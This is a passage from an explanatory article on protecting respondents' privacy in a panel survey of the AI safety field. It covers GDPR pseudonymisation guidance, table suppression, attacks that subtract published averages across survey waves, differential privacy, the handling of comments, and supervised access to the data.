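The court sent the case back to a lower court, so the dispute continues (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

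The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's data protection authorities, had issued guidelines on pseudonymous data in January 2025. The guidelines treat data as personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to a person, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). After the ruling, the EDPB consulted companies, academics and others about revising the guidelines. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) shows that participants asked it to clarify the role of trusted third parties, which include key holders.

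A newer draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), partly answers this. It was open for comment until October 30, 2026, and says that anyone who processes data on another organization's behalf should be judged from that organization's perspective. So if the survey team hires both the key holder and the analysts, the coded answers are still personal data for the analysts, even though they never see a name. An independent outside researcher would be judged separately.

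That researcher may still be able to identify people in a small field. In the EDPB's example, a medical research institute can treat a table as anonymous partly because people who know the patients are very unlikely to obtain it. In AI safety, people who know the respondents are the most likely readers. The draft also cautions against assuming that nobody wants to identify respondents, since motives are hard to prove and can change. It tells organizations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

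For now, a team covered by the GDPR should treat linked answers as personal data, but the rules may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on their position on a reform of the GDPR and other digital laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two sides must then negotiate.

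### Preparing tables

In the invented survey, 480 people answer both waves and there are 480 possible combinations of employer, tenure and role, so each combination has an average of one person. If the team merges the 12 employers into three groups and the 10 tenure bands into three, there are only 36 combinations, averaging 13 people each. Some will still be too small, so the team should usually publish tables with just two of the three characteristics. A table of employer group by tenure has nine cells, averaging 53 people each.

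The team then applies its minimum of 10 people to every cell. This number is a compromise, because even in a group of 10, readers can learn each member's answer if everyone gave the same one. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which a manager sees only the totals for each answer. If all the manager's staff took part and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that all of them are critical. In an organization where four-fifths of the staff put the risk at 10% or more, everyone would give that answer in about one in nine random groups of 10. The team should therefore also merge or withhold any group in which everyone gave the same answer.

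The survey should report averages in whole percentage points. This would still show a rise from 10% to 12.5%, about the smallest change the survey would usually detect in a merged employer group. Rounding to the nearest five points would often hide such a change.

Hiding a small cell is not enough if readers can calculate it from the rest of the table. Suppose the team merges two of the four roles and counts its 480 respondents as follows:

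| Employers | Technical | Governance | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 45 | 25 | 160 |
| Group 2 | 104 | 52 | 4 | 160 |
| Group 3 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 160 |
| Total | 264 | 157 | 59 | 480 |

If the team hides only the 4, readers can subtract 104 and 52 from 160 to recover it. If the team also hides the 52, readers can still subtract 25 and 30 from the operations total of 59. To prevent both, the team has to hide the 25 and the 45 as well. Readers can then tell only that the first hidden number is between 0 and 29. If the table also gives average risk estimates, the team has to hide them for the same four cells, because readers can multiply each average by the number of people and subtract.

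Hiding four cells to protect four people is wasteful, and merging operations with another role would often be simpler. The survey team also has to consider numbers outside the table. In another EDPB example, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A survey team should keep a log of every figure it releases, including those in talks and in replies to journalists, and check each new figure against the log.

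### When one person leaves a group

In a panel, readers can also subtract one wave's published counts from another's. If five people at an organization answer the first wave, one of them leaves, and the other four give the same answers a year later, the difference shows how the person who left answered.

| Respondent | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% |
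| D | 20% | 20% |
| E | 65% | left |
| Average | 22% | 11.25% |

Anyone who knows the two averages and the number of people can work out E's estimate:

5 × 22 − 4 × 11.25 = 110 − 45 = 65

Colleagues will know who left, so they can link the 65% to that person. If E moves to another organization in the survey, the change in that organization's average may confirm the result.

A minimum group size does not prevent this. If 40 people answer the first wave and 39 of them answer the second, both groups are large enough to publish, and the same subtraction works. Rounding protects respondents more in large groups. If averages are rounded to whole percentage points, the result of the subtraction can be off by up to 4.5 points either way for the group of five, and by almost 40 points for the group of 40.

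The calculation also depends on the other answers staying the same, and after a year many will have changed. If the average of the other 39 people rises by one point, the result for the person who left is wrong by 39 points. The danger is therefore greatest in small groups and when waves are close together.

But a team can accidentally remove even this uncertainty. To check whether dropout has biased its results, it might publish two first-wave averages, one for everyone and one for those who later returned. Both come from the same wave, so nobody's answers have had time to change. If only one person in a group left, readers can calculate that person's estimate exactly, apart from rounding. They can do the same if the team instead publishes the second-wave average and the average change for those who returned, because subtracting the change from the second-wave average gives their first-wave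 average.

A safer rule is to apply the minimum of 10 also to the number of people who are in one group but not the other. The team checks this number before publishing averages for two overlapping groups. If it is between one and nine, the team merges groups or withholds one of the averages. The rule is easy to meet for the whole field, since 320 of the 800 first-wave respondents leave, but harder for single employers, especially in later waves, when fewer people drop out. A group of 40 that shrank by 4%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did between its second and third waves, would lose only one or two people.

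Withdrawals create the same problem if the team corrects an old table, because readers can compare the two versions. The team should leave published tables as they are, as the sample promise allows.

### Adding noise to published results

With *differential privacy*, a survey team adds random noise to each result before publishing it, so that the published number would be almost as likely if any one person had answered differently. The EDPB's draft suggests a related test that compares what someone could infer about a person from data with and without that person's record. Differential privacy turns this comparison into a limit on the privacy loss, epsilon (ε). Epsilon also measures the protection that randomized response provides.

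For an average of n answers between 0% and 100%, one person can change the result by at most 100/n points. The team adds Laplace noise with a scale of

b = 100 / (n × ε)

The standard deviation of this noise is about 1.4 times b. With ε = 1, the results for a group of 10 and a group of 400 are very different:

| People in the group | Most that one answer can change the average | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that contains 95% of the noise |
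|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 14 points | ±30 points |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 0.35 points | ±0.75 points |

A true average of 20% in the group of 10 could easily appear as 2% or 38%, and would sometimes appear as a negative number. In the group of 400, the noise would be much smaller than the sampling error.

Noise also prevents the subtraction that exposed E. To calculate E's answer, a reader multiplies the first average by 5 and the second by 4, then subtracts. This multiplies the noise too, so the result has a standard deviation of 200 points and is useless. The same is true for groups of 40 and 39, because the average of a larger group has less noise, but the reader multiplies that noise by a larger number.

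Differential privacy loses much less precision than randomized response because the team adds noise once to the total instead of to each answer. With 200 respondents, a true share of 20% and a privacy loss of 1.1, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for randomized response. But respondents have to trust the team with their real answers, and a court could still demand those answers.

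As with repeated randomized answers, the privacy losses add up. Suppose the team wants a total loss of 1 over four waves and publishes three tables per wave, one each by employer, tenure and role. Every respondent then contributes to 12 averages, so each average can use only one-twelfth of the total. The standard deviation of the noise rises to 4.2 points for a group of 400 and 170 points for a group of 10. If the team publishes only the average for all 480 people in each wave, the standard deviation is 1.2 points. With a small panel, the team can therefore publish a few results for the whole field this way, but not detailed tables.

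The guarantee also covers only the numbers that contain noise. If the team gives a journalist the exact average, readers can use it to try to infer individual answers. Noise also makes small groups' views appear to change more between surveys than they do, so the team should state how much noise it added and include it in the margins of error.

### What to do with comments

The safest policy is to withhold comments and report how many people raised each point, again with a minimum of 10. If only three people made an important point, the team can paraphrase it without mentioning their employers, roles or risk estimates.

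A paraphrase removes a respondent's favorite phrases but may keep facts that identify them. Wen and Li tested a stronger measure by replacing identifying details in artificial interviews with plausible false ones. This halved the average rate at which AI agents identified people, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also mislead honest readers. In a survey, it is better to omit identifying details and publish only the argument. For example, the survey could publish "One respondent expects safety tests to become unreliable" and leave out the project that led the respondent to think so.

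The team can also try to identify its own respondents before publishing. It could give the draft summaries to someone who knows the field well, or to a language model with web search, and remove whatever led to a correct guess. Wen and Li suggest finding the identifying passages by looking at what the model searched for. The team should use only the paraphrases in this test, since a search could send parts of the original comments to outside companies. A failed attempt offers only limited reassurance, because models will improve and respondents may later publish the work they described. Li makes the same point about interviewees whose papers were still under review.

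### Letting others check the results

Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis from published tables, so they cannot check, for example, whether a reported rise in concern depends on how the team treated estimates of 0%. But a file with each person's answers is hard to release safely, even without background facts, because the sequence of estimates can identify people. Merging the 12-point scale into five bands would reduce the possible pairs of answers over two waves from 144 to 25, with an average of 19 people per pair. Rare pairs, such as a move from the lowest band to the highest, would still have only a few people, so the team would have to merge or withhold those too.

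The team could instead publish *synthetic data*, which are records that a program invents to resemble the real ones. Anyone can download them immediately, including critics the team would rather not help. But an analyst can confirm only the patterns that the program reproduced. If the program was fitted to the averages and correlations, it may produce far too few people who moved from 10% to 69%, even if there were several in the real data, so an analyst could not rely on a count of them. If it copies rare cases more faithfully, it may produce something close to a real person's record. The EDPB warns that people with additional information may be able to use synthetic data to learn something new about a particular individual.

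Under *supervised access*, approved analysts work with the real answers on a secure computer, and someone checks their results before releasing them. The analysts can test different treatments of zeros, look for false matches and study the people who changed their minds most. They must apply, wait and possibly travel, and readers without access have to trust the analysts. A data archive should choose the analysts, because the survey team might be tempted to turn down its critics.

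The analysts might also recognize respondents. A contract can forbid them to try to identify anyone, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, since the parties can change or ignore it. It would be safer to choose statisticians from outside AI safety and to remove employers' names from the file unless the analysis needs them.

Combining the two methods may suit a small field best. Analysts write and test their programs on synthetic data, and the archive runs the finished programs on the real answers. The analysts never see a real record, but they may miss errors that would be obvious in the real data, as happened in the Estonian study. Each result also counts as a publication. If one analyst asks for the average of 40 people and another for the average of 39 of them, the archive has to refuse one request, even if both are reasonable.
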